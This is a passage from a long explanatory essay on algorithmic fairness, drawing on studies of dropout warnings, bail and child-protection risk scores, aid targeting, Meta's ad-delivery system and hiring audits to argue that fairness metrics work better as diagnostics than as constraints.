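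Correcting the racial gap in false alarms would not by itself raise the graduation rate. Suppose the state removed 200 false alarms among Black students. Those students were going to graduate anyway, so the number of graduates would stay the same. They could still benefit from losing the label, which students told The Markup was stigmatising and discouraging. If the state instead gave those 200 labels to students who really were at risk, about 10 more would graduate, assuming a label raises the chance of graduating by 4.8 percentage points. If a label has no effect, no more would graduate.

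A student counted as a false alarm may have graduated because of the help they received. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 labelled students would fail to graduate without help, and that 50 of them graduate with it. The number of labelled students who graduate rises from 700 to 750, so the false alarm rate gets worse because the programme worked. An auditor who had only the labels and the graduation records could not tell those 50 students from the 700 who would have graduated anyway.

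The lack of a proven benefit also weakens the case for using race as an input. In a later article in The Markup (2023), Kristin Woelfel, a lawyer at the Center for Democracy & Technology, explained that US civil rights law allows a government to use race only if the use is "narrowly tailored" to a compelling interest. Preventing dropout seems like such an interest, but it is hard to use it to justify a system that doesn't prevent dropout.

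### Choosing schools instead of students

Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether Wisconsin needed individual scores. They trained one model on everything known about each student and another only on facts about the student's school and district, such as average test scores and local incomes. They tested both on about 40,000 other students. The table describes the 11% of students whom each model rated least likely to graduate.

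| | Individual and school data | School and district data only |
|---|---|---|
| Graduated on time | 61% | 68% |
| Average attendance | 88% | 91% |
| Male | 63% | 52.5% |

The individual model was better at finding students who would not graduate. But suppose help raises the chance of graduating by 5 percentage points for anyone who isn't already almost certain to graduate. Helping 1,000 students from either list would then produce 50 more graduates, so the extra accuracy would bring no benefit.

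Targeting schools works in Wisconsin because its districts are sharply divided by income and race. Five of its more than 500 high schools account for 10% of the state's dropouts. Perdomo and colleagues warn against assuming the same of a place like New York City. A state that targets schools can also pay for things that can't be given to one student alone, such as smaller classes. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2025) also argue for targeting schools in the conference version of the study.

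The argument assumes that help raises the graduation rate by the same number of points for students on both lists. If help kept one in eight future dropouts in school, 1,000 places would produce about 49 more graduates if they went to the individual list and 40 if they went to the school list. Help could also do more for students on the school list, who had better attendance and test scores and might need less of it to graduate. The Wisconsin data don't show which is true, because nobody has measured the effect of help on the two lists.

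School-based targeting also misses students who struggle in good schools. About 10% of the students in the test had less than a 90% chance of graduating according to the individual model but were not in the school model's high-risk group. Perdomo and colleagues reply that staff in these schools probably have more time for such students.

### Better prediction or more help

Wisconsin's education department turned to prediction after it failed to get money for direct help. According to The Markup, the department asked in 2011 for $20 million in grants for struggling districts. Governor Scott Walker left the grants out of a budget that cut school funding by nearly $800 million, and the department began piloting DEWS the next year.

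Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, give agencies a way to compare the two kinds of spending. In their model, an agency wants to find the worst-off share β of a population, but it can screen only a share α. It predicts how well off each person will be and screens those with the lowest predictions. The value of the system is the share of the worst-off whom it reaches:

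V = P(screened | among the worst-off β)

This is a true positive rate, so a system that has the same V in every group satisfies equal opportunity. The agency can raise V by screening more people or by improving its predictions, whose quality the model measures by R² (the share of variation explained). The prediction-access ratio compares the two:

PAR = (gain in V from more capacity) / (gain in V from better prediction)

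The agency should pay for extra capacity if its cost divided by the cost of better prediction is less than the PAR. Otherwise, it should pay for better prediction.

Suppose an agency wants to find the worst-off 20% and can screen 20%. If outcomes and prediction errors both follow a normal distribution, the model gives these results:

| Starting R² | Share of the worst-off found | With 10 points more capacity | With R² higher by 0.1 | PAR |
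|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 30% | 33.9% | about 0.7 |
| 0.25 | 43.6% | 57.6% | 49.1% | about 2.5 |

In the second row, extra capacity lets the agency find 14 more of every 100 people in need, and better prediction lets it find 5.5 more. The agency should still buy the capacity if it costs twice as much as the improvement in prediction, but better prediction is the better purchase if the capacity costs three times as much.

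Better prediction is most clearly worth paying for when an agency can barely predict who needs help. In the first row, the agency was choosing people at random, and even a weak model did more good than screening 50% more people. Improving prediction becomes valuable again when it is already nearly perfect and the agency has about as many places as there are people in need. With an R² of 0.9, the agency in the example would still miss about 18% of the worst-off, while perfect prediction would find them all.

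Between these extremes, capacity usually matters more than accuracy. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues proved that a small increase in α raises V at least as much as an equal increase in R² if R² is between 0.15 and 0.85, the target group is between 3% and 50% of the population, and the agency can screen no more people than the group contains. The advantage becomes very large when capacity is tiny. If 20% of people need help and the agency can help only 1%, it will miss at least 95% of those in need however well it predicts.

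Researchers used records of 274,515 German jobseekers to test how well a model could predict long-term unemployment. They trained it on people who became unemployed in 2010 and 2011, then predicted how long people who lost their jobs in 2015 would stay out of work. The model's R² was 0.15, which is typical of attempts to predict life outcomes. About 15% of spells of unemployment lasted more than a year, the German definition of long-term unemployment. Using the model to screen 10% of jobseekers found 28% of these cases, and screening 25% found 56%. To find three-quarters of them, an employment office would have to screen roughly 40% of jobseekers, 25 percentage points more than the share who became long-term unemployed.

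For this model, too, adding capacity generally helped more than improving prediction by the same amount. A much simpler model, a decision tree that fits on one sheet of paper, predicted only slightly less well, and using it instead reduced the system's value by 1% to 8%. An office could make up the difference by screening a few more people, and its caseworkers could understand the rule they were following.

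The framework assumes that screening someone who doesn't need it does no harm, which is not true of a fraud investigation. It also treats finding a person as a success in itself. If Wisconsin labeled twice as many students high-risk and the labels had no effect, V would rise without any more students graduating.

### Risk and treatment effect

A score like that of DEWS measures risk, which is what will probably happen to someone without help. The benefit of helping that person is the treatment effect, the difference that help makes. For people with characteristics x, these are

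risk = P(bad outcome without help | x)

treatment effect = P(good outcome with help | x) − P(good outcome without help | x)

The two can be unrelated. Suppose two groups of students have the same dropout rate for different reasons. Most future dropouts in group A have fallen behind in mathematics, while most of those in group B need to earn money. A school offers tutoring to everyone its model flags:

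| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 100 | 100 |
| Would drop out without help | 40 | 40 |
| Future dropouts flagged | 30 (75%) | 30 (75%) |
| Other students flagged | 10 | 10 |
| Share of flagged future dropouts whom tutoring keeps in school | 50% | 10% |
| Additional graduates | 15 | 3 |

The model satisfies equal opportunity, equalised odds, predictive parity and demographic parity, yet group A benefits five times as much as group B. A better model would hardly change this, because even if the school found all 40 future dropouts in group B, tutoring would keep only 4 of them in school. Group B needs a different kind of help, such as a grant, but the school couldn't learn that from any error rate.

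### Reminders about student aid

Agencies often help the people at highest risk first, partly because they can estimate risk from ordinary records. They usually need an experiment to estimate a treatment effect reliably. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) uses data from two large experiments at the City University of New York. In 2017 and 2018, the university and the non-profit ideas42 sent randomly chosen community college students texts and emails reminding them to renew their applications for federal financial aid. The reminders raised the share who applied by the priority deadline from 37% to 43% in 2017 and from 38% to 50% in 2018.

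Athey and colleagues then used the 2017 data to estimate what would have happened if the university had reminded only half of the students:

| Students reminded | Share of the full benefit |
|---|---|
| The half least likely to apply without a reminder | less than a third |
| A random half | 50% |
| The half with the largest treatment effects, as estimated by a flexible machine-learning model | 68% |
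| The half chosen by the researchers' preferred rule | about 75% |

Sending reminders to the students who seemed to need them most worked considerably worse than sending them to students chosen at random. Many of the students who seemed most in need were probably so unlikely to apply that a text message made no difference. Some had already left college, and the reminders had smaller effects on students who were no longer enrolled.

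The preferred rule first predicts how likely each student is to apply without a reminder. It then assumes that a reminder multiplies everyone's odds of applying by the same amount. If the odds rise by half, a 5% chance of applying becomes 7.3%, a 50% chance becomes 60%, and a 95% chance becomes 96.6%. The gain is largest for students in the middle, so the university should remind them first. This simple rule did better than the flexible model because individual treatment effects are hard to estimate, even from an experiment with 25,000 students.

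The study doesn't show that the university should have reminded fewer people. Texts are cheap, and there was no sign that they discouraged anyone from applying. Rationing them makes sense only if something else limits their number, such as students' patience with messages. The study also measured only whether students applied by a non-binding deadline, not whether those who responded received more aid or stayed in college.

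### Cash transfers in Kenya

Choosing who should receive money is harder than choosing who should receive reminders, because people who gain less from the money may need it more. *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2022) studied a programme in rural Kenya run by the charity GiveDirectly. The programme gave about $1,000, or 75% of an average household's yearly spending, to every household with a thatched roof in randomly chosen villages. Using data on 4,749 eligible households in villages with and without the programme, the researchers predicted how much each household would consume without the money and how much the money would add.

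They then compared the half of households with the lowest predicted consumption per person, which they call the most deprived, with the half predicted to gain most. A household could be in both groups. Without the money, the most deprived half consumed 45% less per person than the half predicted to gain most, but the transfers raised total household consumption 64% more in the second group. The main reason was that larger households gained more from the money and were also better off per person without it.

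To weigh need against gain, Haushofer and colleagues used a welfare function, W, in which extra consumption matters less the more a person already has. For a household of n people who each consume y without the transfer, and whose total consumption rises by Δ with it, the gain in welfare is

n × [W(y + Δ/n) − W(y)]

For small gains, this is roughly Δ times the value of an extra dollar to someone at y. On the average figures, the gains in the two halves are therefore worth the same if an extra dollar does 1.64 times as much good in the most deprived half as in the other. A common assumption is that a dollar's value is inversely proportional to what a person already consumes. A dollar would then be worth about 1.8 times as much in the most deprived half, so the gains there would be worth slightly more.

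Rather than choosing one half or the other, a charity can rank every household by the formula and help those that combine need with a large gain. When the researchers did this in 2022, the best selection included at least as many of the households that would gain most as of the most deprived households, even with strong preferences for redistribution. The published version, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025), concludes more cautiously that choosing households by deprivation alone is unattractive unless the decision-maker's preferences are "extremely redistributive".

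Whether need and gain conflict also depends on the outcome measured. The most deprived households seemed to gain more on an index of food security, which includes questions about skipped meals. Haushofer and colleagues give this result less weight because the index works like a measure per person, and the same sum of money buys less per person in a large household. When they looked at total household food consumption, the conflict returned. Yet a charity that aims to prevent hunger might reasonably care more about the index.

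### Putting the worst-off first

Someone could accept all these figures and still choose to help the worst-off first. Das (2022), in *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, draws on the political theorist Jon Elster to describe three principles for allocating a scarce resource. Institutions may give it to the people in greatest need, to those who will be best off afterwards, or to those who will gain most. US homelessness services mostly follow the first, some selective public schools follow the second, and battlefield medicine follows the third.

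Das doesn't think one principle is right everywhere. Organ transplant systems commonly put sicker patients first, even though patients might do better overall if some received organs earlier in their illness. A system that passed over the sickest would make people fear that society could abandon them too. That fear harms everyone, but a count of successful transplants doesn't include it. In a short emergency, such as a shortage of ventilators, people seem more willing to accept a rule that favors the patients who would gain most.

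A second reason to be wary of choosing people by treatment effect is that some people gain little because of disadvantages they already face. Haushofer and colleagues mention households headed by women, migrants and ethnic minorities, who may lack the market opportunities that let others make good use of the money. A rule based only on gain would then deny them help because of an earlier injustice.

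This reply is stronger for the Kenyan transfers than for the reminders. The poorest households in Kenya gained substantially from the money, so putting them first means accepting a smaller total benefit to help people who need it more. The students least likely to apply for aid were not necessarily the worst-off, since some had left college. Reminding the half least likely to apply raised their application rate by about 4 percentage points, compared with about 9 points for the half with the largest estimated effects. An agency that wants to put disadvantaged students first should measure disadvantage directly rather than infer it from a high risk of missing a deadline.

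An agency with more than one programme can partly avoid choosing between the most deprived households and those that would gain most from cash. Haushofer and colleagues suggest giving cash to the households that would gain most while working to remove the barriers that stop the most deprived from benefiting. The agency would still need to support the most deprived in the meantime, and deciding their share of the budget requires a value judgement that can't be derived from estimated treatment effects.

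## What organisations do with a fair score or a fairness rule

Wisconsin's schools received dropout scores with little guidance on how to use them. Judges in Kentucky received a clear recommendation with each low or moderate score, but they often overrode it.

### Judges and risk scores

After an arrest in Kentucky, a judge decides whether the defendant must post money to leave jail. By 2011, judges could already see a score that predicted whether a defendant would miss court or be rearrested. In June of that year, a new law required them to consider the score. It also recommended no money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk, though judges could still decide otherwise.

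The law professor Megan Stevenson studied the results in 2018. The Intercept (2020) reported that the share of people released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points within months, but more than half of that gain had disappeared by early 2016. The effect on detention was smaller. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) report that the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who were released rose from 63% to 67%. It would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the recommendation. Dropping money bail also doesn't reduce detention among people who would have paid it.

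The recommendation also created a racial gap in bail decisions. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) compared cases that came with the new recommendation to high-risk cases, which had none. The recommendation raised the share of decisions without money bail by 10 to 15 percentage points, and the increase was larger for white defendants than for Black defendants with identical scores.

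Most of this gap came from differences between judges. When Albright allowed each judge to respond differently to the law, the gap shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Judges with more Black defendants had changed their decisions less. Suppose every judge used to waive money bail for 30% of low-risk defendants, and the recommendation raises this to 50% in a rural county and 35% in a city:

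| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| In the rural county | 800 | 200 |
| In the city | 200 | 800 |
| No money bail, before | 30% | 30% |
| No money bail, after | 47% | 38% |

Each judge treats Black and white defendants alike, but there is still a 9-point gap between the two groups across the state, which no test of the score could have predicted.

Albright suggests that a recommendation protects elected judges politically, because they can share the blame if someone they release commits a crime. Judges in racially mixed places may expect less protection. This is only a possible explanation, and the link between a judge's caseload and response was no longer statistically significant once Albright accounted for whether the county was rural. In a later version of the paper, Albright (2025) leaves out the section on race and estimates that the recommendation raised lenient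 decisions by 30% to 40% in cases near the cut-off for high risk, compared with 50% in the earlier version.

Virginia's judges see a risk score when they sentence people. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges changed their sentences in response, but also departed from the recommendations in systematic ways. The researchers detected no gain in public safety or fall in incarceration. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2025) says judges depart from the recommendations partly because they consider young people less to blame for their crimes. Young people are also more likely to reoffend, so their age raises their risk score. A judge who overrides the score for this reason has a different goal and hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

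Many overrides are harder to defend. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90% of the bail judges it studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better, apparently by using information the algorithm didn't have. The comparison measures how accurately judges and the algorithm predict who will break the conditions of release, so it doesn't count mercy in a judge's favour.

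### A risk score in child protection

Social workers in a large Colorado county seem to have benefited more from a score. Teams of about five people read reports of suspected abuse or neglect and choose about 30% of the families to investigate. Grimon and Mills (2025, *Better Together?*) ran a randomised trial there from November 2020 to March 2022, covering 4,681 children. For a random set of families, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 for each child. It handled the rest as usual.

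The score reflected the chance that the agency would place the child in foster care within two years. The developers used placement as a proxy label for serious maltreatment. They left out race, ethnicity and disability. When Grimon and Mills describe how the model works, they mention no constraint on its error rates or selection rates.

Grimon and Mills measured harm using hospital records from across the state. Children whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer later admissions for injuries, or about 132 per 1,000 children instead of 166. Chance could explain this difference (p = 0.068). An index combining six kinds of hospital visit was 0.05 standard deviations lower for these children (p = 0.046). Grimon and Mills had chosen the six kinds in advance but not the index, so the result is promising but not firm.

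The evidence on gaps between groups is weaker. Without the tool, girls, Hispanic children and children from low-income families suffered more harm than other children, and Black children probably did too. The estimates suggest that the tool cut these gaps by 50% to 80%, but they are too imprecise to rule out no change. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant result, which Grimon and Mills later traced to a problem with a software command. They also found that teams with the tool stopped investigating low-risk Black children much more often than other low-risk children. The agency's records listed only 170 children in the trial as Black, so this last finding needs checking in a larger trial.

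The teams investigated more of the children who were coming to harm and fewer of those in better health. They did not achieve these results by obeying the score, since they investigated about as many families as before and did not investigate high-scoring children more often. Grimon and Mills think the score saved teams the work of piecing together a family's history, so they could give more attention to the new allegation. They also think workers considered whether a visit would help, as well as how high the risk was. In their simulations, investigating families by score alone would probably have worked less well.

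In a second trial, supervisors followed the scores more closely. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, studied 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. When supervisors had the score, they placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and provided more services for them. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the study found no evidence that racial disparities grew. Reports are a less reliable outcome than hospital visits, because they depend on who notices a problem and decides to call. In Colorado, the harm index fell with no clear fall in new reports.

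These trials are good evidence that a tool without a fairness constraint can help children and doesn't have to widen racial gaps, but we still don't know whether it narrows them.

### Equalising who sees an advertisement

Some legal agreements require organisations to meet a formal criterion. In 2022 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, settled a discrimination case with the US Department of Justice by agreeing to change how it delivers housing ads. Even if an advertiser targets everyone, Meta's software may show the ad mostly to one group. This matters because online ads are one way people find housing, jobs and credit, as Upturn's *Minimum Standards and an Evaluation of Meta's Variance Reduction System* (2025) points out.

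Meta's Variance Reduction System compares two figures for each group. The eligible ratio is the group's share of all the ads that Meta showed to the targeted audience in the past 30 days. The delivery ratio is the group's share of the times Meta showed this particular ad. The variance adds up the differences:

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

If the eligible ratios are 50% each for women and men, but women receive 60% of an ad's showings, the variance is 10%. The system then changes the advertiser's bids in the auctions that decide which ad each user sees, so that the ad wins more often for men or less often for women. Of housing ads with at least 1,000 showings, the settlement requires 91.7% to have a variance of no more than 10% by gender, and 81% to meet the same limit by estimated race.

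An ad can reach zero variance without reaching anyone new, as Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, pointed out. With the same eligible ratios, the options include:

| | Women reached | Men reached | Showings to women / men | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original delivery | 600 | 400 | 600 / 400 | 10% |
| Reach 100 more men and 100 fewer women | 500 | 500 | 500 / 500 | 0 |
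| Reach 200 fewer women | 400 | 400 | 400 / 400 | 0 |
| Show the ad again to some of the same men | 600 | 400 | 600 / 600 | 0 |

The settlement also counts small and large ad campaigns equally. Imana and colleagues estimated from a sample of 32,867 political ads that Meta could meet the 81% target for race while leaving out the largest 19% of ads, which would exempt about 79% of all showings. They don't claim that Meta does this.

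They then tested the system with 36 pairs of identical ads. They labelled one ad in each pair as a housing ad, which switches the system on, and left the other unlabelled. Without the system, the variance by race was above 10% in all 18 pairs used to measure it. With the system, it was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. Most ads in the gender tests had low variance even without the system.

Meta's system therefore did what the settlement required, but ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average for the same budget, and the cost per person reached rose by 12%. For a hair product ad that Meta would otherwise have shown mostly to Black users and women, both groups being compared saw less of the ad in four of six tests. This is levelling down, even though showing an ad to one person doesn't have to deprive another group of it.

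The loss was avoidable, because an alternative that Imana and colleagues call budget-splitting reached more people in every group than Meta's system did and cost advertisers less. The tests were small, with a budget of $20 per ad. They used ads for things such as golf, university courses and insurance rather than housing, because Meta requires advertisers to label real housing ads, so the results for a large housing campaign could differ. Nobody measured whether Meta's system helped anyone find a home.

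Meta has also voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, where the settlement sets no target. When Imana and colleagues ran the hair product ad, Black users made up 60% to 65% of its audience with no label, 55% to 60% with a job or credit label, and about 43% to 44% with a housing label. This was only one ad, but it suggests that the legal target made Meta's system change the audience more, even though the target was poorly designed.

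### New York's hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that screen candidates with certain automated tools to publish the results of a yearly independent bias audit. The audit reports an impact ratio for each sex and racial group. This ratio works like Upstart's adverse impact ratio, except that the comparison group is always the one with the highest selection rate.

If a tool gives scores instead of yes-or-no decisions, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The city sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool.

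The impact ratio does not measure whether a tool selects good workers. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job that 200 of them would do well, and a tool selects 100 applicants. If it selects at random, its impact ratios will be close to 1 and it will select about 20 of the good workers. Another tool might select 60 of the good workers with a ratio of 0.85, which would look worse in the audit.

Narayanan knows of no vendor that has let outsiders test whether its machine-learning hiring tool predicts job performance. Reporters at a German broadcaster tested one product, Retorio, in 2021. It scored the same video of a candidate much higher after they digitally added a bookshelf to the background or glasses to the candidate's face.

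Few employers seem to publish the audits. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18. The others may not have broken the law, because each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its tool. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation, while state auditors who reviewed the same companies found at least 17 possible violations.

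No general US federal law requires a hiring tool to meet a particular fairness metric. Under the Civil Rights Act, job applicants can challenge a practice that disproportionately excludes one group, and the employer can defend it by showing it is job-related. A tool's validity therefore matters in court, although New York's audits do not measure it. In lending, as noted earlier, the CFPB has dropped its effects test.

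The EU's AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, credit and welfare, to examine their data for bias and allow for human oversight, but it doesn't prescribe a fairness metric. An amendment has postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). EU data protection law already gives people a right to contest many important decisions that a machine makes alone.

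### Fairness as a property of the whole system

Narayanan thinks the debate over whether algorithms can be fair "misses the mark", because an algorithm's statistics have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people. Like Selbst and colleagues, he calls it a category error to treat fairness as a property of the algorithm rather than of the whole decision system. He adds that a decade of work on statistical disparities has drawn attention away from other wrongs.

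Narayanan's main example is COMPAS. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that its false positive rate was nearly twice as high for Black defendants as for white ones, and the argument since then has mostly been about that gap. Narayanan asks whether COMPAS would be just without the gap, since courts would still be locking people up for crimes they might commit, using a score that defendants find hard to understand or challenge. He draws on a distinction that the legal scholar Deborah Hellman made in 2016 between complaints of being treated worse than other people, which are the only kind fairness metrics can capture, and complaints of not receiving what the state owes to everyone.

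The second complaint may be the more serious one in pretrial detention. In a 2022 study that Narayanan describes, Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of various crimes and spending different lengths of time in jail. People found jail so harmful that the researchers concluded no existing risk tool could identify anyone dangerous enough to detain. If they are right, a court that equalised its false positive rates would only distribute unjustified detention more evenly.

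Metrics also don't measure unfairness in who has to use a tool. Employers use automated personality games and one-way video interviews mostly for jobs such as retail and call-centre work, and rarely to hire the software engineers who build such tools. An auditor who examines a single tool can't detect this disparity because the data includes only people who had to use it.

In welfare, a proper appeal is often missing. During the 2010s, Dutch tax officials wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud and ordered them to repay money, which left many deep in debt. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Narayanan lists it among several cases in which officials used automated systems to accuse people of fraud, often based on flawed data and with no opportunity to appeal.

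Equal error rates don't make up for the lack of an appeals process. Suppose an agency wrongly accuses 100 of the 2,000 honest claimants in each of two groups, so the false positive rate is 5% in both. Without appeals, 200 people have to repay money they don't owe. If appeals clear 80 people in the first group and 40 in the second, only 80 people have to pay, but 60 of them are in the second group. Appeals have reduced the total harm and created a gap between the groups, but neither effect shows up in the model's false positive rates, which are still 5%.

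Narayanan says it has been much harder to get organisations to offer appeals than to get them to fix disparities. Appeals need staff, and many organisations buy automated systems to employ fewer people. Vendors often promise full automation, but when something goes wrong, they point to small print requiring a human to make the final decision.

Narayanan also argues that some questions are political. In 2016, journalists found that white residents of US cities were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in an area where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. Amazon said it had chosen areas based on cost and efficiency. A researcher can devise a fairness criterion to justify almost any size of gap, but the criterion doesn't settle how far a company should make up for centuries of segregation. Narayanan thinks that voters will resist even a well-argued criterion if they reject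 the redistribution behind it, and that researchers have done too little to persuade them.

### What the metrics are still good for

One reply is that nobody would have noticed some of these harms without a metric. Narayanan accepts that bias is easier to measure in one central system than in thousands of separate human decisions. The hospital algorithm that used spending as a proxy for illness is a strong example, because researchers found its bias by comparing Black and white patients with the same score.

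Averages can hide uneven benefits too. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of AI systems for targeting social programmes in Colombia and Costa Rica. The systems made fewer errors than the existing methods, but the improvement ranged from about 6% to 23%, depending on people's gender, family type and where they lived.

Metrics have also led to corrections. Amazon scrapped a résumé screener that was biased against women, and a British police force changed a risk tool after concerns that it disproportionately flagged people from poorer areas. Narayanan counts Meta's system as a partial success, and credits public scrutiny and legal pressure for all three. He finds few other cases where treating the problem as discrimination led to an adequate remedy. Small fixes like these may also delay deeper reform, though he admits this is hard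 to test.

In the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, he and his co-authors accept that fairness metrics can warn that a system is discriminating, but they call them "at best diagnostics" that should never serve as constraints. Samad and colleagues call them "useful, but insufficient signals" for a lender choosing between models. They recommend comparing several types of model on both their accuracy and their effects on borrowers.

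The case for using metrics as diagnostics is stronger than Narayanan's title suggests, because studying a whole system also requires comparisons between groups. Researchers found Kentucky's racial gap by comparing bail decisions for Black and white defendants with equal scores. They applied a familiar kind of metric to the judges' decisions instead of the model's predictions. The case for using metrics as constraints is weaker, because Meta's system met its target in the tests while reaching fewer people, and a hiring tool that chooses at random can pass New York's audit.

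### Which metrics carry moral weight

If metrics are to serve as warnings, people need to know which ones indicate unfairness. The philosopher Brian Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, tests them with an imaginary case. Everyone holds a coin marked with its exact chance of landing heads, and people are divided between two rooms. An algorithm reads each mark and predicts heads if the chance is above 50%. It seems perfectly fair, since it uses all the relevant information and treats everyone by the same rule. But with different coins in the two rooms, the expected results differ:

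| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins with an 80% chance of heads | 100 | 0 |
| Coins with a 60% chance of heads | 0 | 50 |
| Coins with a 20% chance of heads | 100 | 150 |
| Selection rate (predicted heads) | 50% | 25% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 14% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 50% |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 60% |

The algorithm fails demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalised odds and predictive parity. Hedden concludes that a fair algorithm doesn't have to meet any of these, and that calibration within groups is the only standard criterion that might be necessary for fairness. Calibration alone is not enough, as the example of the redlining bank showed.

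In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), Hellman defends the relevance of error rates to fairness. She argues that predictive parity concerns what a court should believe about a defendant, while fairness concerns how the court treats people. If a court wrongly detains many people in one group for each person it wrongly releases, but does the opposite in another group, it may be giving less weight to the first group's liberty. She therefore compares the ratio of false positives to false negatives across groups and treats a difference as a sign of possible unfairness rather than proof.

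Her caution is necessary, because the coin algorithm also fails this test. It makes 20 false positives and 20 false negatives in room A, and 20 and 30 in room B, although it gives errors in the two rooms equal weight. Hedden's example is limited, though, because each coin shows its true chance, whereas a defendant's true chance of reoffending is unknown. Arrests are also a flawed proxy for crime, so calibration for rearrest can't show that COMPAS is fair in the way the coin algorithm is. Unequal error rates can't show that COMPAS is unfair either, but they give a court reason to examine the label, the cut-off and how its judges use the score.

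## Building the social goal into the objective

If fairness metrics work better as warnings than as constraints, lenders and agencies still have to choose goals for their systems. One option is to build the social goal into the objective, the quantity a designer sets a system to maximise. The designer then has to estimate how each decision changes people's lives and weigh one person's benefit against another's.

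### Helping one group within a limit on lost profit

Liu and colleagues proposed an alternative to the fairness criteria they had analysed. The bank raises the disadvantaged group's mean credit score, μ, as far as it can while giving up no more than δ of its maximum profit:

maximise Δμ subject to: maximum profit − actual profit ≤ δ

They proved that the best policy is a single cut-off for that group. The bank works down the list of applicants and stops at the peak of the outcome curve or at the limit on lost profit, whichever comes first. In the earlier example, where group A has 100 people, this gives:

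| Limit on lost profit | Loans to group A | Profit from group A | Change in A's mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 10 | +10.5 |
| 5 | 30 | 5 | +11.25 |
| 15 | 50 | −5 | +12.75 |
| 100 | 50 | −5 | +12.75 |

With a limit of 100, the bank still stops at 50 loans, because further loans would hurt the group. Demographic parity does not account for that harm. It leads the bank to make 90 loans to group A, which costs the bank 75 units of profit and lowers the group's mean score by 2.25 points.

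The bank needs to know how a loan changes the credit score of each kind of borrower. It also needs a separate cut-off for group A, and Liu and colleagues say that using one may face legal challenges. Their case for the method is a proof about a model of lending, and they left the problem of errors in the outcome model to future work.

### Combining profit and welfare in one score

A lender that cares about all its applicants can score each of them twice. Rolf, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data*, give each person an expected profit, p, and an expected change in welfare, w. The lender approves anyone whose combined score is positive:

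(1 − α)p + αw > 0

The weight α runs from 0, where only profit counts, to 1, where only welfare counts. Take four applicants:

| Applicant (profit, welfare) | Score at α = 0 | Score at α = 0.5 | Score at α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (3, −1) | 3 | 1 | −0.2 |
| Second (2, 4) | 2 | 3 | 3.6 |
| Third (−1, 5) | −1 | 2 | 3.8 |
| Fourth (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total profit from approvals** | 6 | 5 | 2 |
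| **Total welfare from approvals** | 4 | 9 | 10 |

Raising α from 0 to 0.5 costs the lender 1 unit of profit and adds 5 units of welfare. Raising it further to 0.8 costs another 3 units of profit and adds only 1 more unit of welfare. Rolf and colleagues proved that such diminishing returns are general, so an institution that has so far considered only profit gives up the least profit for each unit of welfare it adds.

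They found the same pattern in data on 39,817 YouTube videos. Profit depended on a video's views, and welfare depended on another model's estimate of how unlikely the video was to promote a debunked conspiracy theory. Starting from the selection with the most engagement, YouTube could have raised average quality by 1.1% while losing 0.1% of engagement. At α = 0.8, a further 0.3% gain in quality would have reduced engagement by 5.2%. The calculation was retrospective, and no viewers were shown the new selection. The researchers checked the calculation on 541 hand-labelled videos, but these labels had also been used to train the quality model.

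Welfare is usually harder to predict than profit, and an inaccurate welfare score can be worse than none. Suppose the lender wrongly estimates the second applicant's welfare gain as −1 instead of 4. At α = 0.5, it still approves all four people, for a total welfare of 9. Raising the weight on welfare to α = 0.8 lowers the second applicant's score to −0.4, so the lender refuses the loan, and total welfare drops to 6.

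Rolf and colleagues saw this happen with data on abalone, a shellfish. The imagined fishery wanted profitable animals but also preferred to take older ones, which does less harm to the population. With 33 training examples, the combined score gave a useful range of trade-offs. With 16, any weight on the ecological goal made the ecological result worse. They also proved a limit on the damage. The loss in the combined objective is at most

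(1 − α) × (average error in p) + α × (average error in w)

The rule is optimal if both scores are calibrated, meaning that people with a given pair of scores bring, on average, the profit and welfare those scores predict. A lender should therefore measure the error in its welfare scores before choosing α.

### From the sum of benefits to the worst-off

Adding up welfare treats a gain to a rich applicant the same as an equal gain to a poor one. Cousins describes a family of welfare functions that lets the designer choose how much priority the worse-off get. If sᵢ is how well off person or group i is and wᵢ is its share of the population, then

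M = (w₁s₁^q + … + wₙsₙ^q)^(1/q)

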